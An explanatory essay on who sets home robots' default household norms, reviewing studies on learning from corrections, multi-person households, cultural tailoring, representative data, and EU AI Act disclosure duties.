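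After 20 answers, the method reached an F-score of 0.63 (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.45 for predicting everyone's average answer. Eight well-chosen answers were enough for 0.60. In another test, 16 people gave complete answers about 11 objects, and five of them accepted the resulting shelf arrangement unchanged. On average, people moved two objects. Even complete answers didn't always produce the right arrangement, partly because people's answers can contradict one another.

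The method assumes that the stored users are, in Abdo and colleagues' words, "representative of the new user". Suppose every stored household puts two bowls together, but a new family uses one for meat and the other for milk. Because the stored households agree about this pair, training leaves **s**<sub>*i*</sub> near zero, and the robot will predict "together" whatever the family's taste in other things. If the family volunteers that the bowls must stay apart, that information can change only *b<sub>j</sub>*. The robot would become slightly more inclined to separate everything, including tea and coffee, but would learn nothing specific about meat and milk.

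Retraining the whole model would help only if enough similar households had joined. If one household in 200 kept the dishes apart, a random sample of 75 would contain none about 69% of the time. A random sample of 1,284 would contain about six, but each person in the survey rated only about a sixth of the pairs, so roughly one of the six would have rated a given pair. These estimates assume random sampling, and early adopters aren't a random sample.

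### Remembering corrections

Newer systems let residents correct the robot while it works, and the robot reuses the correction later. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a robot arm that was packing a container. For each packing task, every participant corrected the arm in two ways, by giving it a single spoken instruction and by guiding a remote expert who steered it. The researchers then rearranged the other objects to see whether the robot could still apply the correction.

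Speech worked as well as the expert for packing objects tightly or loosely and for putting related objects together, but the study couldn't establish the same for protecting a fragile object. When the robot had learned from speech, it got worse at keeping related objects together after the rearrangement. It had stored "group it with Object 2" as a direction and a distance. In a kitchen, this would be like recording a bowl's place as ten centimetres to the left of a jug, when the family meant that it belongs with the milk dishes.

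Other systems store more than one correction. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed five corrections in turn, and by the end the robot had learned preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. But the study told people which preference to teach, so it doesn't show whether they could explain their own household's norms. The robot in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) writes corrections into a file that it can use for the next task.

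In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from BEHAVIOR-1K to test preferences in ordinary chores. It covers tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, with 15 activities in 22 scenarios and 1,596 objects in all. The researchers wrote a preference for each type of chore, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. Their planner learns from instructions and changes people make to its work, and periodically condenses what it has learned into more general preferences.

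In tests with boxes and cylinders on a table, the planner scored 85.5 for applying a preference in a new scene, against 66.7 for a version without preference learning. With everyday objects, the gap was much smaller, at 93.3 against 89.0. Li, Jiao and colleagues noticed that the language model already reflected many common preferences, so they chose distinctive ones for their later simulations. A robot may therefore do much of what households with common preferences want without being told.

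### The case that personalisation is enough

If a robot combined these methods, its original defaults might hardly matter. It could look in the cupboards, ask a few questions and remember the answers. It might not need data from a similar household, because a language model trained on text about Jewish dietary law could infer a lot from the sentence "We keep kosher." These studies also used old models, such as the version of GPT-3 in TidyBot, and current models would probably infer rules better.

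The effort could also be small. Suppose that after dinner the robot by default throws away the rice, loads the dishwasher without rinsing, washes everything together, puts the bowls at the left end of the shelf and asks whoever is nearest. The table shows how many corrections two invented households would need.

| What the household has to tell the robot | Typical household | Untypical household |
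|---|---|---|
| Keep the rice | 0 | 1 |
| Rinse the plates first | 1 | 0 |
| Use a basin | 0 | 1 |
| Keep meat and milk dishes apart | 0 | 1 |
| How to tell the sets apart, for bowls, plates, pans, cutlery and sponges | 0 | 5 |
| Where the bowls go | 1 | 2 |
| Ask the grandmother | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 11 |

At 27 seconds per correction, the typical household would spend about a minute correcting the robot and the atypical one about five. Even if each correction took ten times as long, the atypical household would finish in under an hour. That is little time to spend on a machine that may do the dishes for years, and much less trouble than training a new cleaner. If this estimate is right, the first users' norms would matter for a few evenings at most.

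### Why the defaults would still matter

The estimate assumes that the robot remembers each correction and applies it at the right time, which current systems often fail to do. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested software assistants and found that those that look up past preferences when needed rarely had the right one when they made a decision. Assistants that kept their preferences in a file chose better but applied them in the wrong contexts. A robot with that fault might leave the glasses every night after being told once to leave them because people were talking. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested household assistance. Its agents had trouble when new information replaced old, as when a family moves its bowls to another shelf, and when they had to turn memories into plans. The planners that Han and colleagues tested often failed to follow a stated priority that conflicted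 with their defaults.

If the robot applies each correction properly on nine evenings out of ten, the typical household would have to repeat corrections about 73 times a year for this one chore, and the untypical household about 400 times. The mistakes are also worse in the untypical home. If a family uses 20 dishes at dinner and the robot sorts them with TidyBot's 91.2% accuracy, it will put nearly two in the wrong set each evening. At 99% accuracy, it would still misplace one about every five evenings. Somebody would have to check its work, which takes away much of the benefit of having a robot.

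People differ in how much training they will accept. In *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 15 American households designed controls for a shared robot, mainly to protect privacy. Some participants wanted to do very little training, while others would accept one or two months of it if they could see progress. Several wouldn't own a robot that needed as much management as their own designs would require. A household that has to correct its robot often is therefore more likely to give up on it, and that household's norms would then disappear from the company's data.

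A robot could make fewer mistakes by asking questions, but data from earlier users also influences which questions it asks. Abdo and colleagues group the pairs by how stored users treated them and ask about one pair from each group. With eight questions for 179 pairs, a given pair has on average about a 4% chance of being asked about. The robot also can't ask about meat bowls and milk bowls as different objects if its list has a single entry for "bowl".

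Recent systems use language models to write their questions, but that may not remove the problem. In one version of *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the prompt includes profiles of known users so that the model can learn which kinds of preference are relevant. The interviewer that turns answers into numbered rules likewise receives examples of the tasks the robot will face. If the profiles mention how people like their coffee but not which dishes may touch each other, the robot is more likely to ask about coffee than about dishes.

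An open question could avoid this problem. Asking "Is there anything in this kitchen that must never touch something else?" would reveal separate dishes, a severe nut allergy or a pan reserved for a vegetarian, even if no earlier customer had any of them. The developer would still have to think of the question. Residents could also lead the teaching themselves. According to *EgoAsk* (2026), people who teach household robots often decide when to teach and what to cover. They can raise a subject the robot would never ask about, provided they know the robot needs to be told.

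### Who speaks for the household?

All these methods need someone to give instructions or examples, and most of the studies involved one user at a time. A home may have the person who bought the robot, a partner who washes up, children, guests and a cleaner. If the robot learns from whoever talks to it most, it may learn one person's preferences and treat them as the household's norms.

Li, Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how families would want to handle this. Their 36 participants, aged 3 to 67, came in household groups of two to four to a laboratory furnished as a living room. They drew on floor plans of their own homes and discussed what a robot should do in various situations. A researcher steered a real robot so that they could try out their ideas. Most participants were White, and nearly every household included someone with a four-year degree.

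Most participants wanted a separate profile for each user, so that the robot could announce itself to one person and stay silent around another. This works well for preferences but not for many household norms. If two people want the same bowls at opposite ends of the shelf, the robot can't satisfy both. One participant also pointed out that recognising a user is useless unless the robot also recognises the person standing next to them.

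Conflicts came up quickly. When a mother suggested sending the robot to check on her children in their rooms, her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off, and the mother could imagine the two of them arguing over it. Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls, which parents wanted to adjust as the children grew. In another family, two sons ruled out the living room as the robot's base because their father, who wasn't part of the conversation, was always in that room and wouldn't like it. The robot would have learned the father's preference only because his sons mentioned it.

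Several participants proposed a guest mode, and the researchers recommend one that stops visitors from giving the robot tasks without a household member's permission. This would keep a guest from having the robot throw away the family's rice. But it might also restrict a weekly cleaner, even if she knew the kitchen better than the owner did. The study left out most cleaners because participants had to live in the home at least two days a week.

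The next table combines the designs that participants discussed with a judgement about whose habits the robot would see.

| Person | Can they instruct the robot? | How much does the robot see of how they do chores? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Little, if someone else does the chores |
| Partner | Yes, with a profile | A lot, if they do the chores |
| Child | Within parental controls | Usually little |
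| Guest | Only with permission | Little |
| Domestic worker | Unclear | Possibly more than anyone else's |

The robot could easily take instructions from one person and learn habits from another. If a husband sets up the robot and a cleaner does the dishes, it might follow his rules and copy her way of stacking plates, but have no profile for the grandmother who decided where everything goes. The cleaner may not have agreed to teach a robot that could replace her. Care homes have a similar problem, and *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) warns that rotating staff and visiting relatives make it hard to keep everyone's consent up to date.

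Some systems try to settle disagreements automatically. The method in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) checks whether users' preferences conflict, weighs the arguments for each and selects one, which at least requires the robot to consult more than one person. *COMMET* (2025) covers cases where someone other than the user tries to command a robot that is already doing a task. It gives a language model five examples of how the user handled earlier conflicts and prompts it to choose what that user would prefer.

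This second method can predict a user's wishes well and still favour that user in a household disagreement. If the husband counts as the user and his wife tells the robot to keep the rice, the robot will use his past choices to decide whether to follow her instruction.

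## Who should choose a home robot's default norms?

Even a robot that learns from corrections needs defaults for its first evening and for everything the family never thinks to mention. Engineers, raters and people who write instruction sheets now choose these defaults, often without meaning to. A manufacturer could choose them more deliberately by putting its buyers first or by training on data that represent everyone who will use the robot. It could also vary the defaults by country or community, have the robot ask before it assumes, or fix a minimum set of norms for all homes and leave the rest open.

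### Why a robot can't give several answers

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three ways for an AI model to serve people who disagree. It can present every reasonable answer, which they call Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of views the public accepts. It can let someone steer it towards one perspective. Or it can give each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

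If someone asks a chatbot about leftover rice, it can fairly easily explain that some families keep it and others don't, and let the reader decide. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to teach even a small model to answer this way. But a robot holding the pot has to do one thing with the rice. It could read out the options and wait, but that only helps if someone is there to answer.

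The closest physical equivalent is probably an action that keeps the other options open. If the robot puts rice in the fridge, someone can still throw it out tomorrow. This doesn't always work, because there is no neutral way to wash meat and milk dishes together. Few people would pay $20,000 for a robot that left everything on the counter to avoid choosing.

Matching the spread of habits in a population doesn't suit a home robot either. Sorensen and colleagues note that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and a family wants its bowls in the same place every night. A company could instead give each robot one fixed habit, with 80% always using the left end of the shelf and 20% the right, like the households in the earlier example. But if the company assigned these habits at random, many homes would get the wrong one, and the robots would suit fewer homes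 than if they all used the left end.

Steering is therefore the most useful of the three for a robot. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering. But someone still has to decide what the robot does before anyone steers it.

### Put the buyers first

Buyers pay for the robot and live with its mistakes, so a maker could design the default norms for them, as it would any other feature. The maker knows who its customers are, can ask them what they want, and loses money if it gets the defaults wrong. If it instead guesses at the norms of people who may never own its robot, it could annoy its customers without helping anyone else.

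But a default can stay in place even when most new buyers have a different norm, as in the earlier example. A default that suits the buyer may also not suit the rest of the household. A man may order the robot and be happy with it while his mother can't find her bowls.

### Represent the people who will use it

Basing the defaults on a representative sample of people would correct for who buys first or films chores for money. This approach rests on the assumption that everyone who will live with the robot should count equally, whatever they paid. It would suit a company that eventually wants to sell to most households, because the company wouldn't later have to undo defaults based on its early customers.

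Someone has to choose which population to count, and counting households instead of residents can change the default. Indian households have nearly twice as many members as American ones on average. If equal numbers of Indian and American households had the robot, Indians would make up half of the households but about 65% of the residents. If all the Indian households kept their leftover rice and all the American ones threw it away, counting residents would make keeping it the default, while counting households would produce a tie.

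Sorensen and colleagues also point out that matching a population favours common answers, even harmful ones. Few households keep meat and milk dishes apart, so a robot trained on a perfectly representative sample would still wash them together by default. The company could record extra homes that keep separate dishes, but it would then be weighting norms by how serious it is to break them as well as by how common they are.

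### Vary the defaults by country or community

People from the same culture share some norms, and a robot that started with the right ones would save its owners a lot of explaining. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) cites experiments in which American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more when it followed their own culture's norms. The paper came from CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that later tested the idea in care homes.

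In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan to a culturally adapted robot, a less adapted one or their usual care. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Thirty-three residents aged 65 to 98 completed the trial; 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese.

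Both robots were the humanoid Pepper, which chatted, played music and games, and called relatives, but did no chores. The adapted version started with information about the resident's culture. It might wave at an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. If a resident liked sumo, it inferred that they might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture. The less adapted version started with a smaller, general store of information and might greet an English resident with a bow. Both versions adjusted to individual tastes in the second week.

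The table shows average emotional wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | +6.3 |
| Less adapted robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | +0.7 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | −15.2 |

Residents with the adapted robot did significantly better than those with usual care (*p* = 0.019), as did the two robot groups combined (*p* = 0.031). Most of the difference came from the fall among people without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been upset at missing out. The trial found no significant effect on physical health or loneliness. Wellbeing also did not differ significantly between the two robot groups, the comparison that matters most for cultural tailoring.

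Residents also rated how culturally competent their robot seemed, out of 28. After one week, the adapted robot averaged 20.83 and the other 19.45. After two weeks, the averages were 22.42 and 21.27, so the less adapted robot gained slightly more. This may be because both robots were by then learning about the individual, or because people had got used to them. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from cultural tailoring, but it gives little reason to prefer a cultural starting point to a rough guess followed by learning.

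The main objection to such tailoring is that it stereotypes people. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) discusses starting from Hofstede's national scores, which place each country between 0 and 100 on six scales. The trial's robot used the culture that residents identified with. All 15 Indian participants lived in England, so a robot with a default for each country would have treated them as English. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) adds income to nationality, but people within these smaller groups still differ. Individual values can predict people's behaviour towards robots better than nationality does.

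An unwanted conversation about football does little harm, but household defaults can be more offensive, even when the statistics behind them are right. Indian women do far more housework than Indian men, so a robot built on national averages would ask women its questions about the kitchen. They would often know the answer, but the robot would also be treating the division of labour as a rule.

A company that wanted national defaults couldn't rely on a language model to supply them. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models whom a robot should help first, such as a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. They asked in English (for the United States), Spanish (for Mexico), Chinese and Japanese, and compared the 57,600 choices with national differences in a very large survey about whom a self-driving car should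 spare. The models hardly reproduced the survey's order of countries (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match). Naming the country in the prompt didn't reliably help, but describing contrasting local tendencies did. The models are now old, and opinions about car crashes are an imperfect guide to whom a robot should help first.

A safer way to use culture would be to offer starting profiles and let the household pick one or none. For example, a family could choose a "kosher kitchen" profile, so the robot wouldn't have to infer their religion from pictures on the wall.

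### Ask before assuming

Residents know their own norms, but a robot that watches them may infer the wrong ones. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can work out 50 norms from social interaction. Only 34% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final rules were even partly correct. Claude Opus 5 often produced four or more rules for a single norm, and 41% of its spurious rules concerned particular zones or regions. A home robot might similarly hear one complaint beside the sofa and treat the whole living room as off limits.

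Models seem much better at following a rule that someone has stated. In *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), recent models controlled a simulated household robot through six simulated weeks, including one with a family celebrating the Korean New Year. When the researchers reversed the robot's house rules, 56 of 57 successful episodes stayed successful. This is more encouraging than the earlier results from small planners, which rarely followed an instruction to put a different value first.

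Asking takes residents' time, so the robot has to choose its questions. A question is worth asking if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the trouble it would cause, exceeds the trouble of asking. Suppose a question takes 27 seconds, and a robot that doesn't ask has a 20% chance each evening of putting the bowls in the wrong place, which would waste ten seconds. The expected loss is two seconds an evening, so the question isn't worth asking for one evening. Over a year the expected loss is about 12 minutes, so the question is worth asking if the robot remembers the answer.

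Now suppose there is only a 1% chance that the family keeps meat and milk dishes apart, but replacing a ruined set would take 20 hours of work. The expected loss is also 12 minutes, but all of it comes from the first wash. The robot should therefore ask about meat and milk dishes before it asks about the bowls.

The robot also has to know whose answer counts. All the leading models that Kim and colleagues tested did worst in the week devoted to managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. If the robot asks about the rice and one resident says to keep it while another says to throw it away, the robot has learned only that they disagree.

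### Fix a minimum and leave the rest open

Some rules could apply in every home as a fixed minimum, such as not injuring anyone, not recording people without their consent and not passing on what they say in private. These rules would protect guests, children and cleaners, who may have no say in the robot's settings. They also wouldn't depend on how many households in the data cared about them.

Londoño and colleagues surveyed caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile and found that they shared many ethical concerns about care robots but interpreted and ranked them differently. Families may therefore agree easily that a robot should respect privacy, but still disagree about whether a parent should be allowed to send it into a teenager's room.

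Even safety can involve household norms. In one LUDIUS episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice, and the robot passes only if it moves the cup out of reach. Most parents would approve, but some families give children a sip of wine at a religious meal. A safety minimum also leaves most housework undecided. For example, the robot can safely throw the rice away or keep it, as long as it refrigerates what it keeps promptly.

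### The same dinner under five answers

Suppose a family keeps its leftover rice and uses separate dishes for meat and milk, but hasn't told the robot. Most early buyers throw leftover rice away. Most of the robot's eventual users keep theirs, and so do most people in the family's country. Few people in any of these groups use separate dishes for meat and milk.

| Who or what decides | Leftover rice | Meat and milk dishes | Two people still talking |
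|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Throws it away | Washes them together | Does what buyers prefer |
| A sample of future users | Keeps it | Washes them together | Does what most users prefer |
| Country | Keeps it | Washes them together | Follows national custom |
| Community | Follows the community's habit | Separates them, if it knows the community | Follows the community's custom |
| Residents, when asked | Asks | Asks before the first wash | Waits for a pause to ask |
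| A common minimum | Undecided | Undecided, unless the minimum covers religious rules | Keeps its arm away from their faces |

The answers differ most over the dishes, where a mistake is also most serious. Only asking the family or using a community default protects them, and a community default works only if the robot identifies the community correctly. For rinsing plates or choosing a shelf, a representative default would probably be good enough, since mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

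A maker could therefore combine the five answers. It could apply minimum standards everywhere, ask each family at set-up about mistakes they couldn't undo, and use a representative sample to choose the remaining defaults. When the sample is split, the robot could choose the option that is easiest to reverse, such as keeping the rice.

### What did people ask for?

Someone still has to write the minimum and the questions. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held three workshops at the University of Cambridge to ask people outside robotics companies what they thought about robots that coach people on their wellbeing. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four humanities researchers.

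One participant worried that a robot would treat "users as white western users" and ignore everyone else. Another thought that a robot had to be relevant to all groups, because otherwise "it can only talk about yoga and green juice". The same participant said that the price affects whom it helps. Participants asked for data from different cultures, designers from varied backgrounds, and tests on a wide cross-section of people. They also wanted to know who owned the robot and its data, and one asked for information about how a robot "is trained and how it is not trained".

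These requests support representative data more clearly than any of the other answers, but the participants were a small group recruited at university events, and they were discussing emotional support rather than household tasks such as dishes. Axelsson and colleagues suggest involving the wider public through a process such as a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group chosen by lottery deliberates and decides. An assembly could reasonably decide what a robot may record, but it would be poorly suited to deciding where a family keeps its bowls.

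### Do paid recorders have a claim?

People paid to make recordings have little say under most of these arrangements. They rarely buy the robot, and a sample of future users leaves out those who can't afford it. One could argue that they have no further claim, because the company has already paid for their recordings. On this view, they are like someone who sews expensive suits. She has no right to a suit in her own size, and if her wages are too low, the remedy is to pay her more.

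But someone who films at home supplies not only her labour but also her kitchen and her way of using it, which help the company sell a robot that can cope with unfamiliar homes. If the robot then treats homes like hers as exceptions, other people benefit from the variety she provided. At two dollars an hour, she probably also had little power to negotiate how the company would use the footage.

This supports the claim that the company should label how she did the chore, so that a robot can do it that way on request, and should test the robot in homes like hers before selling it there. It doesn't mean the company owes her a robot. One per cent of the price of 10,000 NEOs is $2 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. The claim is weaker for a worker who folded towels in a studio to a client's specification, because those recordings contain hardly any of her own norms. Many recorders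 might prefer higher pay.

### Must makers document whose homes they used?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act could help. It requires the training data of high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people the systems are meant for, and to take account of the setting in which they will be used. A robot maker subject to it would need at least some record of whose homes its data came from.

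It is unclear whether the rule covers home robots. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, AI in a product generally counts as high-risk if it has a safety role and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to another law firm, William Fry, the guidelines make clear that a manufacturer can't avoid high-risk status by choosing to assess its own product under harmonised standards.

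CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists household appliances for domestic use among the products the regulation doesn't cover. A humanoid that washes dishes could plausibly count as either machinery or a household appliance. If it is an appliance, the machinery rules wouldn't apply, although other product laws might still bring it under the AI Act.

If a home robot counts as machinery, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will reach it late and indirectly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the July 2026 amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which only some of the Act applies directly. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk rules for other regulated products start on the same date, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

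The new machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on data and technical documentation, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, points out that the rules' practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, manufacturers can use the Act's technical standards to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

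Even if these duties apply to home robots, they may reveal little about household norms. They mainly cover health, safety and fundamental rights, so a regulator would probably care more about whether the robot recognises a toddler than about where it puts the rice. Keeping separate dishes might be an exception, since it involves religious freedom. Buyers might also never see the technical documentation, which goes mainly to regulators.

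### What a useful disclosure would contain

A maker could publish the information voluntarily. The table gives invented entries for one robot.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Defaults | Throws away leftovers, doesn't rinse plates, washes all dishes together |
| Questions at set-up | "Must anything in this kitchen stay apart?" |
| Homes | 55% of hours from private homes, 45% from studios, with totals by country, income and household size |
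| Instructions | 70% of demonstrations followed an instruction sheet, with a list of the rules that settled a household choice |
| Tests | Residents moved three items an evening in typical homes and nine in homes unlike the training data |
| Customers' recordings | Used for training unless the owner opts out |

Buyers would probably get the most from the list of defaults, because a buyer who knows that a fifth of the training data came from India still can't tell what the robot will do with the rice. The list contains no personal data. The robot could also recite it, which would suit the workshop participant who wanted a robot to answer questions about its intentions and abilities.

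Researchers and regulators would need the other entries to find out why the defaults suit some homes better than others. Separating private homes from studios would stop a maker from counting a redecorated studio room as another household. The maker wouldn't have to name its suppliers.

Test results would be the hardest entry to produce because residents would have to judge the robot's work. The maker would also have to repeat the tests and update the list of defaults after each retraining, since a new version might treat the rice differently.
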